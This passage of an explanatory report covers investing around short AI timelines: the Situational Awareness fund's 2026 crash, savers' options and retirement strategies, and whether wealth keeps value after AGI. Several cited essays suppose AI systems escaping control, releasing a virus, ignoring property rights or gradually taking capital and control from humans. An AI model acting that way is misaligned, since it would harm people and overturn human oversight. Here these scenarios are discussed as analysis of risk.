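| $45 billion on 1 July | David Faber of CNBC, cited by Kim; also Roytburg | $14.9 billion |
| $24 billion | The Daily Upside | $7.9 billion |
| "Well over" $20 billion | Zuckerman and colleagues | More than $6.6 billion |

The fund had roughly $10 billion left after the July loss, which suggests it held about $30 billion at the end of June. The lower figures may therefore be a month old. The fund reportedly passed $20 billion around the end of May, and the rise in its gain from 270% to 439% means it grew by about 46% in June, which would bring $20 billion to about $29 billion. The $45 billion figure is harder to explain, because Faber gave it as net asset value, which already subtracts debts. It would fit if the fund had closer to $15 billion left than $10 billion. Dina's figure of roughly $30 billion for the July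 loss is 67% of $45 billion, but if the fund started the month with $30 billion, it lost about $20 billion.

Accounts of the borrowing differ too. Roytburg, citing the Journal, wrote that the fund borrowed $3 to $4 for every dollar of capital. Faber said it was leveraged by "as much as four times", which usually means $4 of shares per dollar of capital, with $3 of that borrowed. If the fund borrowed $4 per dollar of capital, it would hold $5 of shares, and a 20% fall in their value would wipe out its capital.

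Neither version can describe the whole fund throughout July. Many of its largest holdings fell 40–50% that month, according to Kim, and with $4 of shares per dollar of capital, a 25% fall would have wiped out the fund. The fund may have started the month with less leverage. If a fund has $2 of shares per dollar of capital and sells nothing while prices fall by a third, it loses 67% and ends up with $4 of shares per dollar. The reported ratio may also cover only listed shares, not private stakes such as Anthropic. The sale to Citadel brought in at most about $14.4 billion. If the sale cleared all the debts, the fund had owed no more than about $1.40 for each dollar of the roughly $10 billion it had left.

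Faber reported that Citadel bought every public position, including the shorts. Zuckerman and colleagues wrote that it bought only the shares the fund had bought with loans. Hedgeweek's *Citadel acquires majority of Situational Awareness equity book after big losses* (2026), based on a Reuters report, also reported that the fund kept some public shares. Two newsrooms reported a partial sale, so it is more likely, but the fund's later filing doesn't settle the question because it doesn't separate shares the fund kept from shares it bought back. According to Dina's headline, the fund sold its Anthropic stake, but Reuters and Fortune reported that the fund kept it, and the fund still held it in November.

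### From August to October

Prices rebounded as soon as news of the sale came out. By midday on 30 July many of the fund's former holdings were up 15–25%, according to Kim. Over the following week CoreWeave rose 47%, SanDisk 33% and SK Hynix 19%. Before the purchase, with only two trading days left in July, Citadel's flagship fund was roughly flat for the month. It finished July up 5.9%, its best month since 2022.

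In August Citadel told its investors that it had shed more than 80% of the risk it had taken on, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel offloads 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio*. It had made almost 100 block trades, which are large, privately negotiated sales, worth more than $4 billion in total. That is about a quarter of $16 billion, so it must have sold the rest in the ordinary market or offset it with other bets. In November the trade publication Risk.net gave Citadel an award for the deal in *Hedge fund of the year* (2026), noting that it had unwound the positions at a profit.

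Jane Street lost $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about a decade, partly because of bets on Asian shares. According to Doherty and colleagues, Jane Street said the crash had left its stake in the fund flat for the year. Since the fund was up 80%, Jane Street had probably put in more money during 2026, at higher prices.

In August the SEC subpoenaed major Wall Street banks for information about the fund's trading. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) noted in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* that such an inquiry does not mean a firm is the target of an investigation, and may end without action. The fund said it would cooperate and that it expected regulators to look closely at a high-profile fund with a large loss.

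The fund was soon buying again, although accounts differ on when. *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a new $400 million bet on 6 August, while Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* says the fund returned to public markets in September. On 30 September it held more than $440 million of the Australian AI cloud company SharonAI, about $90 million of four other companies, and call options on Nebius, SanDisk, Bloom Energy and a fund of memory companies.

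AI shares fell again in October, as investors reconsidered what the companies were worth and how they would pay for their expansion. SharonAI dropped 58% that month and another 11% by mid-November. The filing shows only what the fund owned on 30 September, so the fund may have sold before the fall. If it kept all its SharonAI shares, it lost about $275 million. That is less than 3% of a $10 billion fund, and without borrowing the fund would not have faced a margin call.

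### Had AI progress slowed?

There is little sign that the fund crashed because AGI had started to look further away. Kokotajlo and Dwarkesh Patel both moved their AGI forecasts to earlier dates during 2026, Patel after the crash.

Demand for AI was also growing. On 29 July, the day the fund was looking for buyers, Microsoft reported that its cloud business had grown 43%, compared with the 40% analysts expected, and forecast 45% for the next quarter. The week before, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that shortages of memory, land, power and construction workers were holding the company back. AMD raised its estimate of the 2030 market for one type of AI server processor from $120 billion to $220 billion. Kim collected these figures to show that demand was strong, but all three companies profit when investors believe that. Microsoft's growth is better evidence than AMD's estimate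 because customers had already paid for the services. Anthropic's revenue in the quarter that included the crash was twelve times that of a year earlier.

Aschenbrenner's technology and infrastructure forecasts from 2024 were mostly holding up, as Dubach had found in May. In its financial year ending in January 2026, Nvidia's sales passed the $200 billion he had predicted. Huang's list of shortages included power and memory, which Aschenbrenner had expected to be bottlenecks.

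In July 2026, the forecast of AGI by 2027 still had 17 months left to run. Memory companies' share prices that month are poor evidence for or against it.

### Thesis, timing or structure

Kim argues that the fund's ideas were right and that borrowing ruined it. Even after the July fall, Nebius, Bloom and SanDisk were up by well over 100% on average for the year. Buying only those three in January, without borrowing, would have beaten the fund's 80%. Stanciuc also blames risk management rather than the thesis. But Kim names three of the best performers, and a fund that also held the weaker shares would have gained less. Without borrowing, it would not have made 439% by June.

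Forecasting AI is also different from forecasting share prices. After SanDisk and Micron shares more than tripled in the second quarter of 2026, buyers were already paying for much of the growth Aschenbrenner expected. Even with the same AI forecast, each dollar invested in them now had less to gain and more to lose. Yet the fund had bought more of them that quarter.

Share prices in October are also evidence that forced selling doesn't explain everything. Nebius fell 35% and the former bitcoin miner IREN fell 41%, although Situational Awareness had no leveraged holdings left to sell by then. Some of the doubt about what AI suppliers are worth would therefore have existed in July even without margin calls. Of the three beliefs behind these purchases, the one that failed was about other investors' enthusiasm. Spending on AI was still rising, and the crash isn't evidence about whether AGI is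 near.

The rebound happened partly because the fund had sold, so waiting another week might not have saved it. While the fund still owed money, traders knew that more shares were coming to market and had reason to wait for lower prices. That pressure ended when the shares passed to Citadel, which could hold them as long as it liked.

The fund nearly failed mainly because of its structure. The lock-up kept many clients' money in place, but the banks could ask for more collateral at any time, so a large part of a bet on the next several years depended on lenders who could change their minds within a day. The fund was concentrated in shares that many other investors owned, and its short positions in software stocks increased the losses. It also had few staff for the amount of money it managed. A regulatory filing in June listed eight employees, and in November the fund was still looking for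 a chief risk officer, according to Hedgeweek. The investment bank Jefferies had earlier declined to act as the fund's main broker because of concerns about its hedging.

A short timeline can push an investor towards this structure. Someone who expects the gains to arrive within three years has little time to build up capital slowly, so each year without borrowing seems to mean missing potential gains. But lenders base margin requirements on the current share price, regardless of what the borrower expects in 2027.

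By November Aschenbrenner was planning to borrow again. Hedgeweek, citing the Financial Times, reported that he was discussing a relaunch, informally called "Situational Awareness 2.0", with investors and banks, including Jefferies. JPMorgan had stopped lending to the fund after the crisis. The fund had grown to about 30 employees, and Aschenbrenner was considering raising new money in 2027, but neither the fundraising nor the return to leverage was final. Anthropic's listing could strengthen his position. In July, when Anthropic's shares were worth close to $1 trillion in total, the fund offered its stake at a 20% discount. Anyone who had bought at that price would be up about 75% if Anthropic reached its target valuation of $1.4 trillion.

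## How do individuals arrange their savings around short timelines?

Private savers with short timelines have published their strategies, mostly on forums. The usual plan is to own shares in AI companies and chip makers, sometimes with a small stake in options that pay only if the stock market soars. Savers who do this without borrowing avoid the margin calls that nearly destroyed Situational Awareness, but they can still lose what they spent on options if the market soars after the options expire. Others with equally short timelines have stopped saving for retirement.

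### The advice of 2023 and 2024

*How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI* (Habryka, Eden and colleagues, 2023) is an early, detailed discussion of what someone with tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars might buy. It took place on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI.

Will Eden, a biotech investor, thought it extremely hard to predict which companies would profit most. He favoured a fund that holds the whole market because it automatically ends up with more of whatever rises. Noah Kreutter, who had worked in quantitative finance, preferred shares in companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, plus call options and a bet against long-term bonds. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who once traded for Jane Street, looked for purchases that would cost little if the AI forecast proved wrong.

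Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, felt that buying only a broad fund meant accepting the market's view of AI, which he didn't share. His final plan put about 50% in broad index funds, 20% in a technology or AI fund, 2–5% in options, and 3–5% each in Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC and the equipment maker ASML.

A few months later, the LessWrong user lc (2024) described a simpler plan in *My simple AGI investment & insurance strategy*. lc put a sizeable part of a portfolio into call options on whole-market indexes that expired in two to three years. Their strike prices, the fixed prices at which the owner may buy, were 30–40% above the current level. Sellers charged little because a broad index rarely rises so far so fast, and lc thought they were ignoring the chance of an AI boom. The options were also insurance, because they would become valuable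 in a boom that made lc's skills worthless. Within months the basket of options had doubled in price, which lc attributed partly to lucky timing.

### What each strategy assumes

Someone who buys shares in chip makers has to believe that sales will beat what today's price already reflects. Eden doubted that an ordinary person could judge this in 15 hours of research. Mowshowitz answered that anyone who buys an index fund already owns these companies, so owning somewhat more of a few is a small risk. He avoided TSMC because of the geopolitical risk. Kreutter held TSMC almost entirely through call options, which limited what he could lose.

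**Betting against long-term bonds.** This makes money if interest rates rise sharply, as they might if investors came to expect AGI. A bond pays fixed sums, so its price falls when new bonds pay more. If a 20-year bond pays $5 a year on $100 and the market rate jumps from 5% to 10%, its price drops to about $57. Someone who had shorted it would gain about $43, minus the $5 a year owed to the bond's lender. Mowshowitz warned that rates could fall for years before rising, in which case an investor would run out of money before the bet paid off. One commenter estimated that betting against 30-year bonds had cost about 2% a year on average since 1977, then found a paper that put the cost nearer 0.5%.

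A fixed-rate mortgage is a safer version of the same bet. A household that borrows at 6% keeps paying 6% even if the market rate reaches 15%. Mowshowitz had one and called it an already good trade that AI made better.

Cash, held in money market funds or short-term government bills, suits someone who expects higher interest rates or lower asset prices but doesn't know when they will come. The interest it earns rises with market rates, but the holder misses the gains if share prices soar first.

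For most young people, future pay is worth much more than savings, so their biggest bet on AI timelines may be their choice of career. Kreutter advised readers to earn as much as possible early and to skip graduate school. Suppose a degree costs $100,000 in fees and lost pay, then raises earnings by $15,000 a year. Recovering the cost takes almost seven years, so someone who expects AI to take the job in five would expect to lose money on the degree. A commenter who had left a highly paid technology job for Oxford replied that graduate school also provides connections, credibility and time for research. Mowshowitz also expected reputation and relationships to keep their value, and he warned against plans that would ruin people if life stayed normal for longer than they expected.

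### One option, three outcomes

Suppose a saver has $100,000 in a fund that tracks the US stock market and costs $100 a share. The saver moves $5,000 of it into three-year call options, which cost $1 for each share covered and give the right to buy 5,000 shares at $150 each.

| What happens | Fund price after three years | Options pay | Savings with options | Savings without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
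| AGI arrives in year two and shares boom | $200 | $250,000 | $440,000 | $200,000 |
| AGI arrives in year five | $130 | Nothing | $123,500 | $130,000 |
| No AGI | $122 | Nothing | $115,900 | $122,000 |

If AGI arrives in year five, the saver forecast it correctly but still ends the third year $6,500 worse off than someone who made no bet on AGI. The saver has to buy new options to keep the bet going, and spending 5% of savings on them every three years uses up about 14% of the money after nine years.

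An option that expires before AGI can still make money. lc argued that AI progress might impress investors years before AI automates much of the economy, and that they would then pay more for the options. Suppose the fund reaches $130 after two years and investors have begun to expect a boom. A $150 call with a year left might sell for $5, so the saver could collect $25,000 three years before AGI. If investors instead changed their minds a few months after the options expired, the saver would get nothing. The bet therefore depends on when other investors change their minds, which could happen for reasons other than AGI's arrival.

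A saver needs a forecast for the next three years, not just a long-range one, to judge whether the option is worth buying. Each $1 option pays $50 if the fund doubles within three years, so it breaks even on average if the chance of doubling is 2%. Two people might both give AGI a 50% chance within ten years but disagree about the next three. If one thinks AGI has only a 1% chance of coming in that time, the option is a bad buy. If the other puts the chance at 10% and expects the fund to double in half of those cases, the option has a 5% chance of paying $50, which makes it worth $2.50 for each $1 spent.

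### Do such options lose money on average?

In early 2025, when the S&P 500 index of large US companies stood at about 6,100, Sapphire's *Tail SP 500 Call Options* recommended call options with strikes of 10,000 to 12,000 that expired between 2028 and 2030. Each extra 1,000 points on the strike roughly halved the price. If the index reached 14,000 by the end of 2028, the 12,000 calls would pay about 100 times their cost, which implies a price of about 20 points each, or a third of 1% of the index.

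One reader asked who would sell calls so cheaply. Another answered that sellers probably expect the next few years to resemble the last century, when most such calls would have expired worthless. The price of the 12,000 call implied a 1.8% chance of profit, while by Sapphire's count the index had doubled in 4.3% of four-year periods since 1927. That makes the call look cheap, but 4.3% is only about four periods, which could come from one or two booms because neighbouring periods share most of their years.

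A commenter on the 2023 discussion cited 2013 research suggesting that long-dated calls with strike prices far above the current market price lose a lot of money on average. A common explanation is that some buyers treat these calls as lottery tickets and bid up their price. The commenter had also heard that hedge funds sold such calls for extra income, and that some of those funds later disappeared.

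Supporters of the strategy reply that index calls are unusually cheap. An option costs more when traders expect larger swings in the underlying asset. When Nvidia shares cost $147, a two-year call at $300 cost about $14, so it would pay only ten times its price if Nvidia tripled. A reader with an options background estimated that the index calls assumed swings of only 13–15% a year. That reader added that a 10,000 call for 2029, then worth about 170 points, would be worth 370 if traders came to expect swings of 20%, even with no move in the index.

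They also point out that people buy insurance even though it loses them money on average. A worker with two years' pay in savings who might lose ten years' pay to automation could reasonably accept a poor average return for money that arrives when the job disappears. But this works only if the event that ends the job also raises the index. The profits could go to private companies outside the index, and one of Sapphire's readers noted that higher interest rates could hold down share prices even as profits grew.

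The 2013 research predates the AI boom, so it can't show whether sellers have priced this boom correctly. It is still a reason for buyers to explain why they would know something the sellers don't. Buyers also face costs that the simple example leaves out. Few people trade these options, so the gap between buying and selling prices is wide. If an option costs 25 points to buy and sells for 15, someone who buys and sells it the same day loses 40%. US tax rules also treat S&P 500 index options as if their owner sold them every December, so a saver can owe tax on gains that later vanish.

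One of lc's options was a three-year call with a strike price of $750 on a fund that tracks the S&P 500, equivalent to an index level of about 7,500. In late 2026 the index stood near 7,450, more than a third higher than when lc bought the option. A call that expired at that level would pay nothing, although lc could have sold it earlier at a profit. Sapphire's 2028 calls, with a strike price of 10,000, will reach that price only if the index rises another 34% in about two years.

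### What later accounts report

*Investing In AI* (Kyars, 2025) described a portfolio with 80–90% in companies such as Nvidia, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Kyars was also considering call options on Google's parent, Alphabet, that expired in about three months and would break even only if the share price rose 13–14%. Over three months, such a bet depends on investor sentiment about one company and has little to do with when AGI arrives. Kreutter and Mowshowitz had both warned against using short-dated options to bet on an AI forecast. Kyars acknowledged that more expert investors might be on the other side of the trade, and decided to stay with large technology companies for now.

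Early in 2026 another LessWrong writer reported holding 30% of their wealth in two-year S&P 500 calls and 30% in chip companies. The writer suggested that most people with two years' salary saved should put 10% of their wealth into such calls, then clarified that this meant a fixed sum of about a fifth of a year's pay, or perhaps less, because the pay a person could lose to automation doesn't grow with their savings. Later that year, the writer's own calls had more than doubled in value.

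Most other reported results are also good. A commenter who rearranged part of a portfolio to match Habryka's plan was up 30% in less than four months. At the end of 2024, a reader tested the six large companies Kreutter had named, the same six as in Habryka's plan, and found that they had returned about 60% a year. An AI index fund that Eden had mentioned gained only 12% in 2024. In a later review, a participant judged that buying chip companies had worked well and betting against long-term bonds less well. About 18 months after lc's post, a commenter wrote that its thesis had been "basically right" and still held.

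These results come from people who chose to post during a long rise in AI shares, and people who lose money have less reason to write about it. A second reader pointed out that the 60% return partly reflected higher risk, but was still good after adjusting for that. None of the results can show that an owner's AGI date was right, because rising spending on chips would have produced the same gains even if the date was wrong.

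### Saving less, or not at all

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported that he still has the retirement account he opened at Google but has not paid into it for about ten years. He thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left. In August 2025, The Atlantic reported that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, expected everything to be automated before he could draw a pension, if people were still around.

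Other people expect abundance. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that saving for retirement "won't matter" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). The LessWrong post *Rational retirement plans* argues that savings are useless if superintelligence kills everyone, and that extra savings hardly matter if it goes well, because technology will let each dollar buy so much. The post puts superintelligence within 20 years and concludes that people in their twenties to forties should reconsider saving for retirement.

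The argument leaves out the possibility that the forecast is wrong, as well as a future in which people survive, lose their jobs and still need money. In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, Schrager (2026), who describes herself as an AI optimist, told readers not to count on abundance. She thinks one likely future is that AI raises productivity as earlier inventions did and people still need savings.

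Tiarsmith (2026), in *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement*, compares the choice to stop saving with the average American retiree's state pension of $2,095 a month. A person who stops paying into a workplace account also loses the employer's contribution. Suppose a worker pays in $10,000 a year, the employer adds $5,000, and the money grows 5% a year after inflation. If the worker stops for ten years and retires 20 years after that, they will have about $500,000 less at retirement, in exchange for $100,000 of extra spending during those ten years.

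Few people have a forecast confident enough to justify saving nothing. If someone thinks there is a 60% chance that savings will be useless by retirement, each dollar saved is worth 40% as much as it otherwise would be, which is a reason to save less but not to stop. One rule of thumb on the Effective Altruism Forum is to multiply normal saving by the chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on a historic scale, will not have arrived by retirement. Someone who puts that chance at 40% would save 40% of the usual amount. The rule excludes people who expect to lose their jobs soon, since they may need more savings.

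Older workers have a similar reason to save more. The Center for Retirement Research's *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned* (2026) examines whether workers over 55 in jobs exposed to AI leave work early. Someone forced to retire at 60 instead of 67 has seven fewer years to save and must fund seven more years of retirement.

On 18 November 2026, Annapurna asked LessWrong readers in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* whether shorter timelines had changed their habits. The first two commenters to reply opposed stopping. One argued that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the 20% chance of having a whole life ahead. The commenter who thought lc's thesis had held up was spending less to have more wealth after AGI. Most people seem to agree that they should keep saving. Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*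 summarises a Business Insider newsletter poll in which about 94% of some 200 respondents said they would stick with their plans, although business newsletter readers who answer polls are not a representative sample of the public.

### Should people who expect disaster bet against the market?

Since at least 2024, the economist Tyler Cowen has argued that people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe should bet on falling share prices. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he told them to buy put options. He said their gains on AI shares don't show what they believe, because someone who is totally wrong about AI can still earn a normal return on shares. "It is your shorts, whether explicit or implicit, that reveal your true soul," he wrote. Cowen doesn't expect a disaster and is reluctant to bet on falling prices overall.

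Many people who fear AI favour owning shares over shorting the market. The newsletter Slow Boring replied to Cowen that people worried about AI safety had mostly given its author optimistic advice about shares, including buying Nvidia and call options on index funds. Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reproduces an essay that compares Cowen's view with the case for owning AI shares. An AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe would probably be very profitable first, so a person who shorted the market could lose everything during the boom.

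The disagreement depends on whether share prices would fall before the disaster. Puts would pay off in time for their owner to use the money if AI first caused wars, blackouts or financial panic, but not if it killed everyone without warning. Soares expects little warning. He told his interviewer that an escaped AI would probably act faster than the one in his 2025 book, which releases a virus some time after its escape. Cowen's challenge is stronger against people who expect several years of visible damage.

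Even that person would struggle to find a suitable investment. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance that AI will crash the market in the next 20 years, but has no idea when. That is about 0.5% a year, so a one-year put would have to pay 200 times its cost to break even on the AI forecast alone. If shares cost $100, a put with a $70 strike price might cost $1 and pay $30 if they fell to $40, or 30 times its cost. Payouts from ordinary crashes would recover some of the cost, but the owner would probably lose money for years.

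Someone who gives the crash a 50% chance within ten years has a better case for buying puts. That is about a 7% chance each year, so a put that pays 15 times its cost is enough to roughly break even on average. People with the most alarming forecasts therefore have the strongest reason to buy puts, unless they also expect no warning.

A short position has no expiry date, but it can trigger margin calls, and a long boom could ruin its owner before the crash. Funds that bet on sudden market swings tend to lose value in calm years, because they keep replacing expiring contracts with more expensive ones. In a direct bet on extinction, an optimist could pay a pessimist $1,000 now in return for $2,000 in ten years if the world still exists. For the pessimist, this is a loan at about 7% interest. The pessimist gains nothing from the bet without spending the money, and after spending it may be unable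 to repay the loan.

A good hedge would last for decades, cost little each year and pay out early in a crisis, and its seller would still be able to pay. No such product seems to be on sale. Saving less may be the closest thing to an implicit short. Someone who stops buying shares for retirement can spend the money now, while it is certain to be useful, and loses nothing to expired options. But if the forecast is wrong, that person will have less to live on in old age.

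## Would the winnings be worth anything after AGI?

Money won by betting on AGI would be worth a great deal if AI took people's jobs while shops, banks and shareholder registers still worked. It would be worth little if AI made everyone rich, and nothing if AI killed everyone. People who stop saving for retirement because they expect AGI are mostly counting on one of those last two outcomes. Most of the value of owning AI shares comes from the disruptive years before either outcome.

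### How useful is a dollar in each future?

An extra dollar does more for someone who has just lost a salary than for a billionaire. To value an investment, take each possible future and multiply its probability by what the investment would pay there and by how useful a dollar would be to the owner. Then add up the results:

V = p₁X₁m₁ + p₂X₂m₂ + p₃X₃m₃ + …

Here p is the probability of a future, X is the payoff in that future, and m is the usefulness of a dollar then, with a dollar spent today counting as 1. The owner of $100 of shares does better to keep them if V is above 100, and to sell them and spend the money now if V is below 100.

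Economists often assume that the usefulness of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to how much a person already spends. A dollar is then four times as useful to someone whose spending has fallen to a quarter of its former level, and a fiftieth as useful to someone whose spending has risen fiftyfold. The example below uses those two figures, with invented probabilities and payoffs.

| Future | Probability | What $100 of AI shares becomes | Usefulness of a dollar | Contribution to V |
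|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays an ordinary industry | 50% | $60 | 1 | 30 |
| Disruptive transition | 20% | $400 | 4 | 320 |
| General abundance | 20% | $1,000 | 0.02 | 4 |
| Catastrophe | 10% | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | 354 |

During the transition, AI does much of the work that used to earn people a living and its suppliers make huge profits, but people still have to buy food and housing with whatever they own. The transition could last a few years or several decades.

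The average payoff is $310, and $200 of that comes from abundance. But an owner who can already have almost anything gets little from another $1,000. Abundance therefore adds only 4 to V, and 90% of V comes from the transition.

That result depends on the owner losing their income. For someone whose job would survive the transition, a dollar in that scenario has a usefulness of about 1, so the transition adds 80 and V falls to 114. Buying the shares is then barely better than spending the money.

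The value of the winnings also depends on property rights. During the transition, a government might nationalise AI companies or tax away their profits, or the people who control the most powerful AI might ignore shareholders. If the owner were certain to lose the shares, V would be 34, and spending the money would be much better than holding them. Holding is worthwhile only if the owner has at least about a 21% chance of keeping the shares. That chance may be lowest when the shares are worth most, since voters who have lost their jobs would have good reason to tax the companies that replaced them.

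### Should a believer spend the money instead?

Some people on AI forums argue that a bet on short timelines only ties up money until it becomes useless. In their example, a machine pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. By then its owner is either dead or so rich that $100 makes no difference, so nobody should pay for the machine the day before the payout. Knowing that, nobody should buy it two days before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day back to the present. On this view, someone who is sure that AGI is close should take more holidays instead of buying assets, and since a few people's holidays can't move world markets, bond yields could stay low even with AGI close.

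The argument works if AGI can lead only to abundance or catastrophe. With the payoffs in the table, someone who is certain that AGI is coming and gives abundance a two-thirds chance and catastrophe one-third values $100 of AI shares at about 13, and should spend the money. But if the same person gives the transition a 10% chance, abundance 60% and catastrophe 30%, the shares are worth 172. Even a small chance of a transition in which a dollar is very useful can make the shares worth holding.

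AI shares also differ from the machine because their owner may be able to sell them at a profit and spend the money before AGI arrives, as Nvidia's early shareholders could. The machine is more like an investment that pays out only when AGI arrives.

Two people who expect AGI in the same year can disagree about whether to save if one expects a sudden jump to abundance and the other expects ten difficult years.

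### Would today's owners keep their advantage?

*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024) argues that wealth will count for more once AI can replace human labour. Today, money often fails to buy talent. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion when he founded Blue Origin in 2000, but the company has fallen far behind SpaceX, which started two years later. The best people are rare and hard to recognise, and many care about things other than pay. AI would remove those obstacles, because anyone with enough chips could run many copies of the best AI researcher.

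People without capital would lose their work as their main source of bargaining power. Governments would depend less on their citizens and have less reason to look after them. Rudolf doubts that voters would choose to redistribute the wealth, since according to one historical study, large past reductions in inequality came from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. Whoever held a lot of capital when AI replaced labour would then have a permanent advantage.

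Many readers took the essay as advice to accumulate money. Rudolf later wrote in its LessWrong discussion that opening with a claim about money had probably been misleading, and that the main worry was people's loss of leverage over powerful institutions. The essay does say that AGI raises the stakes of personal finance over the next two to ten years, but it urges readers to do something ambitious about AI in that time instead of taking a safe job to build up savings.

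*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, explains why an early lead in wealth could last. When there are already enough hammers for every pair of hands, another hammer adds little. Building more tools has therefore tended to lower the return on owning them and raise wages, which has limited inequality. Robots that need no human hands would stay useful however many there were, so capital owners' share of income, historically 20–40% in rich countries, could approach 100%. Without heavy redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition, and among them to those who saved the most.

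The type of capital would matter too. Poorer American households with any wealth hold much of it in their homes, and an ordinary house doesn't help make chips or robots. Trammell expects company shares to do better, and young private companies to do better still, though most savers can't buy those. He also distinguishes dividends from share prices. Suppose a share pays $4 a year and buyers want a 4% return, so it sells for $100. If AI doubles the dividend to $8 but buyers can now earn 12% elsewhere, the price falls to about $67. An investor who lives on the dividends is better off, but one who bought call options on the index loses the whole stake.

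*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) makes the opposing case from the history of the aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics in almost every society. They had the money to build the factories and railways, yet they lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, in many countries without violence. New companies captured most of the growth, and landowners had no simple way to buy a stake in each. Investors also know less than managers about what a company is doing, and that gap would be far wider if AI systems ran the company.

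The essay argues that even small losses to AI agents would add up. If 1% of people's capital passed to AI agents in each round of growth, people would have only about 37% left after 100 rounds. The essay estimates that established owners keep less than half of new value today. At that rate, three complete turnovers of the economy would leave them with less than an eighth.

People could own a smaller share of the economy without becoming poor. If their share fell from 100% to 1% while the economy grew a thousandfold, they would own ten times as much as before. The essay predicts that most people will live better during this period, even as control passes to AI systems. This outcome could therefore satisfy an investor who wants to cover living costs but would disappoint one who wants a say in the future.

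Both essays predict that ordinary people will lose influence. They disagree about whether today's rich would keep theirs, which depends largely on whether AI systems can own things. Shareholders receive AI's earnings if AI remains property, but AI agents that can keep and reinvest their earnings would become a new class of capital owners.

### Would anyone honour a share certificate?

*On owning galaxies*, a forum essay, argues that shares in an AI company will not one day buy moons and galaxies, because property rights depend on someone with the power to enforce them. The Aztecs' gold did not protect them from the Spanish, and a superintelligent AI with its own goals would have no reason to respect entries in a government database. The essay adds that an AI that did care about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it was built.

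The blogger Scott Alexander replied in the comments that there is a possible middle course, in which AI might simply follow its developer's written rules, which require it to serve users and obey the law. The company leaders and officials in charge would mostly be rich people who benefit from the existing order, and nobody would have time to replace it during a rapid transition. Money could then keep its value.

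Alexander doesn't think this should worry people much. His 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, places the scenario in which a few oligarchs own everything on a "tiny shoreline of possibilities" between annihilation and limitless plenty. Even then, he expects the rich to give away enough for everyone to live well. He cites a pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to donate 10% of his wealth, and jokes that the worst outcome is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

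A small probability does not answer the financial question, as the 10% example shows. Alexander's stronger point is that if the rich or the government provided for everyone, a dollar in the transition might be no more useful than a dollar today. One LessWrong commenter thought generosity towards distant strangers was too fragile to rely on.

Government support would be more reliable than charity. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare a basic income paid in cash, free public services, a state investment fund, and shares given directly to citizens. Cash payments last only as long as the state keeps making them, while citizens who own shares can vote and receive dividends wherever the company moves. Trammell and Ho also note that rich countries already support many people whose work the market doesn't value, including the elderly, so payments could continue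 after AGI.

Redistribution would leave the owner with fewer AI shares and make each dollar less useful to them. Suppose the government took half of the owner's shares in the transition and used the money to support people who had lost their jobs, and this support made each dollar half as useful to the owner. The transition would then add 80 to V instead of 320.

### AI shares as insurance

Some savers buy index options as insurance against losing their jobs to AI, and investors might buy AI shares for the same reason, even at prices that look too high. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this motive. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface and most of an appendix. AI agents using Anthropic's Claude wrote the rest from Chen's outline, revising the paper until it passed most of a set of tests. Chen then corrected a few errors by hand.

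The model has a typical household, which can buy listed shares, and a group of AI owners, who hold private stakes that the household can't buy. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI. In the main example, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by 25% (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75).

AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before the singularity and 32% afterwards. Total dividends also grow by half, so AI dividends become 3.2 times as large, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%.

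The household in the model is very cautious, so a 25% loss makes a dollar about three times as useful to it. AI shares pay the most when the household most needs money, so it will pay extra for them. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their annual dividends and other shares for 13.3 times. With a 0.1% chance, the figures are 10.4 and 9.8.

A risk of extinction makes the insurance less valuable, because people who die can't use the payout. If one singularity in five kills everyone, AI shares fall to 20.5 times dividends and other shares to 12.0, still assuming a 1% yearly chance of a singularity. Government support also lowers the premium, because people who expect it have less reason to pay for the insurance. Chen's paper includes a larger singularity that multiplies total consumption by ten but halves the household's income. A 30% tax on the AI owners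 would instead raise the household's income to 3.5 times its old level, even with more than a quarter of the proceeds wasted.

The model shows that fear of AI could push up the price of AI shares, but it doesn't measure how much of the actual price is due to that fear. Its inputs are assumptions, and investors may be paying more simply because they expect AI profits to grow. The paper compares its results with the technology-heavy Nasdaq index, which has gained roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, and attributes part of the gap to higher earnings.

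Chen also reports that the AI testers missed an error in one proposition, which says that a cautious household might block AI development that would benefit society overall, because it can't insure itself against losing out. This is true only if the extinction risk is removed, and Chen traces the mistake to the original outline. The price calculations don't depend on the proposition.

A retired person with a safe pension would gain little from paying the higher price, because it buys protection against a loss that other people face.

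### A race to save before AGI

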